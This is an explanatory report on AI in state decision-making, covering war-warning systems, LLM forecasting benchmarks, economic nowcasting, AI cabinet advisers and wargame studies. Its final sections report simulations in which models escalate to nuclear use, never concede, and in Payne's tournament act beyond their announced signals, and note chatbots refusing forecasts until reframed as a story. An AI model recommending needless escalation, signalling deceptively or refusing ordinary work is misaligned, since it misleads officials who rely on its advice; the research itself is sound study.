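The signs included extra maintenance on nuclear missiles, full car parks around the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) takes these examples from East German files. KGB officers in London also had to watch for lights in buildings at night and track the price of blood at donor centres, although the Nuclear Museum points out that nobody in Britain paid for blood. A computer would eventually weigh all the indicators together.

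Each of these things might happen before an attack, but most also happen for other reasons. A full car park is evidence of war only if car parks fill up more often before wars than at other times, and there had never been a nuclear first strike to compare with. The method of collection made the problem worse, because an officer ordered to look for signs of an attack will report the night when the lights stayed on, and is less likely to report the many nights when they went off as usual.

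Historians disagree about what effect this had in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board called RYAN a "major factor" in Soviet fears that the exercise might be cover for a real strike. The board described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, and the reports made them more anxious. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* recounts that the board also discussed Soviet reliance on a computer program created in 1979 to assess the risk of an American strike. The National Security Archive likewise regards the war scare as real and dangerous.

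Miles thinks the story is wrong. He found in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. Intelligence officials were still arguing over which indicators to use, and did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be made. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf thought the project a waste of time. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also concludes that RYAN was not operational during the exercise.

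Most accounts of a near-war depend on one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

Miles has the stronger case about the computer, because an unfinished system could not have warned Moscow. But some KGB posts had received lists of indicators by February 1983, and officers' reports could have worried leaders without any computer. The Soviet memoirs that Miles cites don't mention leaders panicking, which makes this less likely. The KGB's archives might settle the matter, but they have never been generally open to scholars.

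### Language models against the best human forecasters

A language model can give a probability for a question that no dataset of past cases covers. Forecasting software typically breaks the question into parts, searches recent news, has one or more models estimate the probability several times, and combines the estimates. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

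The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with human forecasters on ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from statistical series, including one on armed conflict, and others come from prediction platforms where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). A year later Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, still behind the superforecasters, who scored about 0.085 according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

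By July 2026 the gap between superforecasters and models had almost closed. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models, reported scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own Foresight-v3, which correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

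That month the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

The human score is the weak point of this comparison. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions from the ones the newest models answer, so comparing their scores requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* includes one forecaster's further objection that, with so many systems entering, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest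 in the result, but the objection is sound for any single system that barely passes.

Tournaments on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoid the problem because people and bots answer the same questions during the same months. Ten professional forecasters form one team and the ten best bots another. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

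| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the bots well mattered a good deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate open contest, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing agents, but a year earlier he had written that such systems could not compete with the best people.

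Prediction markets, where many people bet money on outcomes, may still forecast better than AI systems when trading is heavy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the prices in busy markets. Some models may also score well partly because they copy market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Copying a good price is a sensible way to win a tournament, but it doesn't help a leader whose question is secret, because there is no market on it.

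### Tests on events the model has read about

The quickest way to test a forecasting system is a back-test, in which researchers ask it about past events as if they had not happened yet. They might ask a model in 2026 for the chance, as of January 2022, that Russia would invade Ukraine. But the model was trained on thousands of articles about the invasion, so a forecast of 95% may reflect those articles rather than an ability to predict. Researchers call this leakage.

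Telling the model to ignore everything after January 2022 does not fix this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably identify when they learned a fact or whether it was available at the date in question. It proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, dating each one and allowing only those from before the cut-off.

Leakage can also come from outside the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which researchers limit a search engine to pages from before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One result, a page explaining how the Electoral College works, doesn't mention the attack but ranks highly only because of what happened later.

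The choice of test questions can reveal the answers. If researchers write questions about 2025 from that year's news, they are unlikely to include a company that closed in 2024, although forecasters in 2024 could reasonably have asked how it would perform the next year. A model that assumes every company in the test is still in business will therefore score higher than it would on questions written in advance.

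ForecastBench avoids these problems by asking only about events that are still unresolved when the forecasts are made. The drawback is that questions about the more distant future can take months or years to resolve. Anyone offering a government a system that "would have predicted" a famous war should be able to show forecasts made before the event.

### From short questions to strategic surprise

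Tournament questions have a deadline and exact rules for deciding the answer. Typical questions in the spring contest, according to Metaculus, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest horizons and towards statistical series. Somebody also had to think of each question first, and a leader may be surprised by an attack because nobody on the staff thought to ask about it.

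Habits that help forecasters win tournaments can make their forecasts less accurate when the world changes suddenly. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their instructions that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice for most questions, but it lowers the forecast probability of any departure from the status quo, including a surprise attack.

A much more useful warning may barely improve a forecaster's average score. If one of 200 possible crises happens, a forecaster who gave every crisis a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0050. A forecaster who gave 10% to the ten most dangerous, including the one that happened, and 1% to the rest gets 0.0046. The second forecaster gave a far more useful warning, but the difference in scores is about a fortieth of the gap between Grok 4.20 and the superforecasters, so it could easily go unnoticed in a league table.

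A government preparing an invasion may try to deceive forecasters by calling its troop movements an exercise and planting reassuring stories in the news coverage that the models use. Tesla, by contrast, has no reason to hide its deliveries from forecasters. Searching for more evidence will not necessarily help if that evidence is deliberately misleading.

Leaders often also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a neighbour will attack if they send troops to the border, and whether it will attack if they don't. These are hard to score because only one of the two conditions can occur, so the forecast for the other can't be checked. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. It is still unknown how far the systems' skill declines on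 less traditional questions.

Back-tests can't easily show how well language models forecast major strategic surprises, because the famous past ones are all in the training data. Live tests can, but slowly. If such a surprise occurs once every two years, collecting 20 would take 40 years, and developers replace their models every few months.

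## AI in economic planning and cabinet government

Economic forecasters get more practice than forecasters of war, because statistical offices publish new figures every month and anyone can compare them with the forecasts. But the figures come late. France publishes its first estimate of growth in GDP, the total output of the economy, 30 days after each quarter ends. A central banker who sets interest rates in mid-March therefore has no official growth figure for any time after December. Nowcasting fills this gap by estimating the current state of the economy from the data already available.

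### How a nowcasting model works

One model at the Banque de France needs only the last GDP figure and a survey of manufacturers. André, Bessec and Goulby (2025), in *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, give its equation for the first month of a quarter, which in words is:

growth this quarter = c + φ × (growth last quarter) + β₁ × (change in deliveries) + β₂ × (expected change in production)

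The constant and the three weights are the values that best fit growth data going back to 1995. The equation changes in the second and third months as new survey answers arrive. Another of the bank's models uses 60 monthly series, including share prices and German industrial production, and weights each by how closely it has moved with French GDP.

A machine-learning model also works out the form of the equation. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) describes one that forecasts the US economy. The model first predicts the historical average for every quarter and measures the error in each. It then tries two ways to correct those errors. One is a straight-line relationship with a single indicator, and the other is a small decision tree, which groups past quarters by criteria such as whether banks were willing to lend. The model tests both on quarters it held back, adds a small fraction of the better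 correction to its forecast, and repeats the process with the errors that remain. The final forecast is the historical average plus these corrections.

Some of the resulting weights make obvious sense. New claims for unemployment benefit, for example, count heavily in the unemployment forecast because people file claims before they appear in the official rate. Other weights are less reliable, because such a model typically learns from about 250 quarters of data, which include only a few recessions.

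### What central banks use

Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports that most of the 31 central banks surveyed in 2026 still rely on traditional models to analyse the economy, but most of their economics departments now also use machine learning or other AI. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, respondents rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. The SEACEN Centre (2026), which serves Asian central banks, found that 89% of those it surveyed had adopted AI.

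AI "adoption" can mean very different things. At the Bank of Canada, researchers use payments data to estimate the current state of the economy and analyse companies' earnings calls for signs of spare capacity, while a software bot files documents for the payments staff. Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe these uses in *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* and warn of overreliance on automated decisions. They also note that developers keep changing the data behind AI tools, which makes past results hard to reproduce. This is a problem for a central bank that has to explain a year later why it raised interest rates.

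Economists have also tried adding language models to existing forecasting methods. De Bondt and Sun, in *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT score how strong activity sounded in business-survey releases. The scores improved nowcasts of euro-area GDP, even beyond the central banks' own staff projections, although André and colleagues note that the improvement was absent in 2023–24. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), a language model combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and did better than a simple average, particularly for forecasts a year ahead.

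Finance ministries need the same estimates to plan budgets, but most of the published evidence on accuracy comes from central banks and academics.

### Accuracy against older methods and people

Goulet Coulombe compared several machine-learning models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of US economists. The table shows each forecaster's typical error (root mean squared error) divided by that of a simple model that uses only the past values of the series, so a ratio below 1 means the forecaster was more accurate than the simple model. The first figure in each cell covers 2007–2019, and the second covers the post-pandemic period up to early 2025.

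| Forecast | LGB+ | Random forest | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, one quarter ahead | 0.67 / 1.39 | 0.86 / 1.43 | 1.07 / 1.15 |
| Unemployment, four quarters ahead | 0.87 / 1.56 | 0.90 / 1.45 | 0.91 / 0.49 |
| GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 0.91 / 1.07 | 0.93 / 1.06 | 0.90 / 1.20 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.90 / 1.03 | 0.96 / 1.18 | 0.86 / 1.59 |

Before the pandemic, LGB+ was clearly better than the professionals at forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead, and about as good otherwise. Afterwards, both machine-learning models did worse than the simple model in every comparison. The professionals were much better than the machine-learning models at forecasting unemployment a year ahead, but worse on GDP and inflation. The later period covers only 13 quarters for GDP and unemployment, and the simple model did badly on unemployment, so those ratios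 are better for ranking the forecasters than for judging their accuracy.

A live test of language models gave a more favourable result. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models search the web and estimate 16 US indicators every hour until each official release. The official figures did not yet exist, so the models could not have seen them. Over six months the best model, GPT-5, was as accurate as the median estimate of the professional economists whom Bloomberg surveys. Three tests found no evidence that the models had copied published forecasts.

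The test gives more weight to indicators whose surprises usually move share prices, such as inflation and employment. The tie therefore hides large differences between indicators, and a model could score well overall but poorly on housing. All four models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

André and colleagues set chatbots a harder task, asking early-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to estimate French growth in past quarters without any data or access to the Banque de France's surveys. Outside the pandemic years, the chatbots' typical error was about 0.20 percentage points, and the bank's own models did better. The chatbots were more accurate when asked in English than in French, even though the question was about France. They also sometimes refused to forecast unless the researchers asked for a story in which the bank's governor announces the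 figure in a speech.

### When the past stops being a guide

Including the pandemic years reversed the ranking. The best chatbots had a typical error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 2.9 for the bank's two main models. A model fitted to ordinary business cycles cannot detect from a survey of factory deliveries that the government has closed the shops. Economists call such a change a structural break, because past relationships no longer hold.

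This is weaker evidence for the chatbots than it seems. Their training data covered the pandemic, and André and colleagues could only instruct them to ignore it. It is somewhat reassuring that their explanations did not mention the virus much until February 2020. But the chatbots beat the Banque de France's usual models, which the bank had set aside during the pandemic in favor of a dashboard of high-frequency data.

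The next break came when central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022. US production of materials such as chemicals and paper had usually fallen before a recession, and when it fell again, LGB+ and the other statistical models predicted a recession that never came. Goulet Coulombe finds that only the professional forecasters avoided this mistake, though they were hardly confident. Higgins (2025), in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*, notes that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey put the chance of a recession at 48% to 63% from mid-2022 to the end of 2023.

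People's judgement can also be fitted to the past. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) examines why forecasters missed the 2021 surge in inflation. Those with experience of earlier inflation did better than those whose experience came from the calm decades before the pandemic, as did statistical methods that drew on older history. The comparison of forecasters doesn't control for other differences between them. Still, it suggests that ministers would do well to ask whether any economic model's training data includes a period like the current one.

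### When people respond to the policy

A model can also fail because the government acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

A simple example uses inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

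unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose everyone has expected inflation of 2% for decades. Unemployment is 5% when inflation is 2%, but it falls to 4% when inflation reaches 4%, because employers hire more when prices rise faster than the wages they agreed to pay. A model fitted to these years estimates that each extra point of inflation cuts unemployment by half a point. The government then announces that it will run inflation at 6%, and the model predicts unemployment of 3%. But workers and companies build the announced 6% into their wages and prices. Expected inflation now equals actual inflation, so unemployment stays at 5% while inflation rises to 6%.

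The government needs a theory of how people will respond to the change, or evidence from places that have already made it. More data from the years before the change would not help, since the model described those years correctly.

The US tariffs of 2025 caused a related problem for GDPNow, a nowcasting model at the Atlanta branch of the US central bank. GDPNow is a conventional statistical model that estimates the components of GDP separately and adds them up. CEIC's *How gold flows (and tariffs) distort the Atlanta Fed's recession model* (2025) explains that traders rushed gold into the United States early that year to avoid the coming tariffs. Imports subtract from GDP in the national accounts, and the imported goods normally show up again as sales or stocks, but the stock figures arrive later. On 28 February, GDPNow's estimate of annualised growth dropped from 2.3% to −1.5%.

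*A Comment on GDPNow* (Calculated Risk, 2025) identified the distortion on 3 March, and the Atlanta Fed soon produced a version of the model that left out gold. The standard model's final growth estimate was −2.7% and the adjusted model's was −1.5%, while the first official figure was −0.3%. Most of the adjusted model's remaining error came from company inventories, which added 2.25 points to growth when the model had predicted 0.30. Statisticians had adjusted the inventory figures by hand to account for the surge in imports, and the model could not predict those adjustments. In April, professional forecasters had expected slightly positive growth (Atlanta Fed, 2025). They were wrong about the direction but closer than the standard model.

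GDPNow's overall record is better than one bad quarter suggests. Its final estimates missed by an average of 0.51 percentage points before the pandemic and 0.65 from 2021 to early 2025. But a minister who looked at the headline figure in March 2025 could easily have mistaken a rush of imports ahead of the tariffs for a collapse in the economy.

### The AI adviser in the UAE Cabinet

Cabinets mostly need to know what will happen if they change a policy, and the Lucas critique implies that this is the hardest thing to predict. In the United Arab Emirates, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign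 trade* lists its tasks as analysing decisions in real time and offering technical advice.

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a more elaborate system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised assistants estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. The system will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved an AI-supported procedure for issuing its decisions, meant to speed them up. In November it approved another platform, FedAI, to spread AI across government services (*UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, The National, 2026).

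The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, gives no accuracy figure for the Cabinet AI Advisor. The 92% customer satisfaction it reports is for priority digital services used by the public. Middle East AI News reports that AI speeds up the drafting of laws by as much as 70%, but presents this as both the aim and the result of an earlier project, so it is safer to treat it as a target. Either way, the figure measures drafting speed and not the quality of the laws.

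The government could test the adviser fairly cheaply by recording its predictions of each proposal's cost and effects before the Cabinet decides, alongside the ministry's own estimate, and comparing both with what happened. This would take years for some policies, but budget costs usually become clear within a year or two.

If all 32 assistants run on the same language model and use the same approved sources, their agreement may also seem more impressive than it is, because their answers are not independent.

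### Judging ministers on how fast they adopt AI

In April 2026 the government set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Over that period, it will judge ministers partly on how well they adopt the change and how quickly they carry it out, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

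This does not require ministers to accept the AI's recommendations. A minister could use the system for every proposal, reject half of its advice and still count as an enthusiastic adopter. But rejecting advice takes time, because the minister has to find the fault, ask officials for another analysis and explain the disagreement to colleagues. If an assessor sees only that a file moved slowly, a careful minister will seem reluctant to use the system. Overruling the AI is also personally riskier than following it, because a minister who follows bad advice can blame the system that the government told everyone to use.

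The effect might be small. Ministers who use a system often may learn where it goes wrong, and the government's plan to train 80,000 employees includes them. Middle East AI News reports that the programme's policy component follows the principle "human leads, AI enables". Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert quoted in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), says that people will remain responsible for checking the inputs and for the final decision, though he spoke as an outside commentator. The government could reduce the pressure by counting a well-argued rejection of the system's advice as successful use. It could also publish how often ministers overrule the advice and whether they were right to.

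### Kazakhstan's AI board member

Kazakhstan has gone a step further and given an AI system a vote. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented the system, called SKAI, on 2 October 2025 as an independent member of its board. SKAI analyses regulations, the fund's internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). It can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, as Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

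SKAI, which runs on the Kazakh language model Alem LLM, first took part in a board meeting of the Samruk-Kazyna fund on 17 October 2025. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chaired the meeting. The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The news agency Fergana asked whether SKAI's appointment would help the fund or was merely a publicity stunt.

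SKAI's vote counts even if every other director thinks its reasoning is poor, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone. Its vote could also decide the outcome when the other directors are evenly split. If the board has been too cautious or too generous to certain companies since 2008, a system that learns from its record may vote the same way. Assessing how much SKAI matters would require its voting record, the cases in which other directors disagreed with it, and the rules on who is legally responsible for its vote.

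### The US tariff formula of April 2025

The governments of the UAE and Kazakhstan announced their AI advisers, but in the United States critics suspected that officials had used one without saying so. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on countries around the world. For many of them, the rate was the US trade deficit with the country divided by that country's exports to the US, then halved. If a country sold the US goods worth $100 billion and bought $40 billion in return, the deficit would be $60 billion and the tariff 30%.

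The office of the US trade representative said it used this method because calculating the full effect of each country's trade policies would be "complex, if not impossible" (Confino, 2025). The White House objected to the simple description and published a version with Greek letters, which Politico judged to be much the same. Economists at a conservative think tank said the calculation also used the wrong value for one variable, inflating the rates (Fortune, 2025).

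Users of the social network X then noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested a similar formula when asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits. The technology website The Verge tried the same thing and got much the same results, according to Dawn.

This does not show that officials used a chatbot. Users had asked the chatbots for something easy and told them that trade deficits were the problem, and dividing the deficit by the volume of trade is an obvious answer. An official in a hurry could have worked out the same formula by hand, and the chatbots would still have given it. Drafts, chat records or testimony from the people who did the calculation would be far better evidence.

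## What language models recommend in international crises

The wording of users' requests probably shaped the tariff formula that the chatbots suggested, and language models' recommendations in military crises also depend heavily on how researchers set up the question. In some experiments the models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, while in others they almost never recommended using them. These results matter even if no government lets a machine launch a missile. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but that models may still influence the assessments and options those humans receive.

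### Early wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, copies of a single language model played eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. The countries had colours for names and short histories that resembled those of real powers. Each day, every country chose from a list of 27 actions, which ran from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. Another model then summarised the consequences. Some games opened with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

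Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most escalated even in games that began peacefully, often suddenly and unpredictably. The models built up their forces against one another and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. Their written reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. The researchers also cite older work in which heavily automated wargames led to nuclear use more often than other wargames, perhaps because the software gave too little weight to non-material harm.

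No people took part in this experiment, so it can't show whether human leaders would have done better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

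### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

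On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder runs from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Actions at the nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which pushed the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

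The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. "Tactical" use means strikes on military targets, and "strategic war" means an all-out attack that includes cities.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
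| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated the less severe action it had chosen.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Many diplomats would call that a withdrawal, but no model ever gave up anything it had held at the start. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

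The models also differed in how far their signals could be trusted. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but mostly went further than announced once the fighting approached nuclear use. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of them, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only on crises without a deadline would have thought it cautious. However, the scenarios also differed between the two sets of games, and Payne acknowledges that the effect of time pressure cannot be fully separated from that of the scenario.

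### Nuclear use or nuclear threats?

The most quoted number from the tournament, 95%, refers to two different things. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is about signals, but in the same release Payne says that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. According to the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical use, also in 20.

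Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives the rate of tactical nuclear use as about 75%, rather than 95%. The lower figure probably counts players rather than games. The percentages in the table imply that 32 of the 42 players (76%) reached that level, whereas the 95% includes every game in which at least one player did.

Payne's count of nuclear use also includes some threats. Two of the steps above tactical use on the ladder are a threat to destroy cities and a final warning, so a player who jumped straight to either counts as having used a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. Even if these occurred in three separate games in which nobody ever used one, players would still have used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games.

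### Why the models escalated

The rules rewarded escalation. A model that made a concession fell behind on territory, and the scoring gave no credit for lives saved. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason but that "all options must be considered" when a nation faces annihilation. The models also played the roles of two leaders, one of them a dramatic, unpredictable man with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini cited this leader's reputation when it explained its moves.

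These features made escalation more likely but not inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude began one game in the first-strike scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence about an imminent attack had "significant gaps".

The models' training data may also affect what they recommend. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026), who both work on wargames, argue that the classic writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and says far less about how to end a war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie offer this as a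 plausible explanation, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to test it.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models without a game, so there was no opponent or score. They gave the models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and asked what a particular country should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every one five times, for about 380,000 responses.

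The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model's answers in one area were a poor guide to its answers in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended against escalating more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

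The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option, and on 11% they included both a nuclear option and no escalation. The researchers shuffled the options each time, but this probably explains little of the variation, because the models only slightly favored particular positions in the list.

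Suppose that a model recommends a conventional threat four times out of five and a nuclear threat the fifth time. An official who asks once has a 20% chance of receiving the nuclear recommendation. It will come with a confident rationale and no hint that the model usually recommends something else. The 43% figure allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, then five answers will all match it with probability p⁵, and

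0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43

On this estimate, a single query returns something other than the model's usual answer about one time in six. The true rate is probably higher, because some questions are more finely balanced than others. Two ministries could ask the same model the same question and get opposite advice. An aide who dislikes the first answer could also keep asking until the model gives one they prefer, and show the minister only that.

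Asking a model the same question several times and reporting how its answers split would reveal the inconsistency. It would not show which answer is best, and a model that answers consistently isn't necessarily safe, as Gemini's record on nuclear use illustrates. It is also unclear whether five human experts would agree more often, since Jensen and colleagues did not ask any. But a leader who consults five experts can hear them disagree, while a leader who sees one answer from a model can't tell whether it would answer differently if asked again.

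### The country and the language in the prompt

The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since countries' nuclear policies differ. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias. Added pressure had a smaller effect than changing the country. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic strike as a possible response increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect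 on the other five models.

Language can matter much more than this. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country in the last round of an imaginary contest over a resource. Only this country had nuclear weapons. A launch would win the contest immediately, and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent gave each model the same problem 30 times in each of four languages. These are the shares of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch:

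| Position of the country it advised | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with the enemy | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

When a country was winning easily, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 53% of answers in English but 13% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most answers regardless of the language.

A second test suggests that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question. Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet to do all its thinking in either Japanese or English. For the winning country, the model recommended a launch in 37% of answers when told to think in Japanese and 93% when told to think in English. The rate without either instruction was 40%, as the table shows, so one sentence telling the model to reason in the language it was already using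 more than doubled its launch rate.

Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims. The Japanese answers used more moral language. Among Claude's English answers for the winning country, 1 of the 13 with moral words recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 without. The moral language may have accompanied the decision without causing it. Switching to another language is no safeguard, because French lowered Claude Sonnet's rate of recommending a launch for the winning country to zero but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 100%. Allied governments that consult the same model in their own languages could get different advice about the same crisis.

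### One model in three experiments

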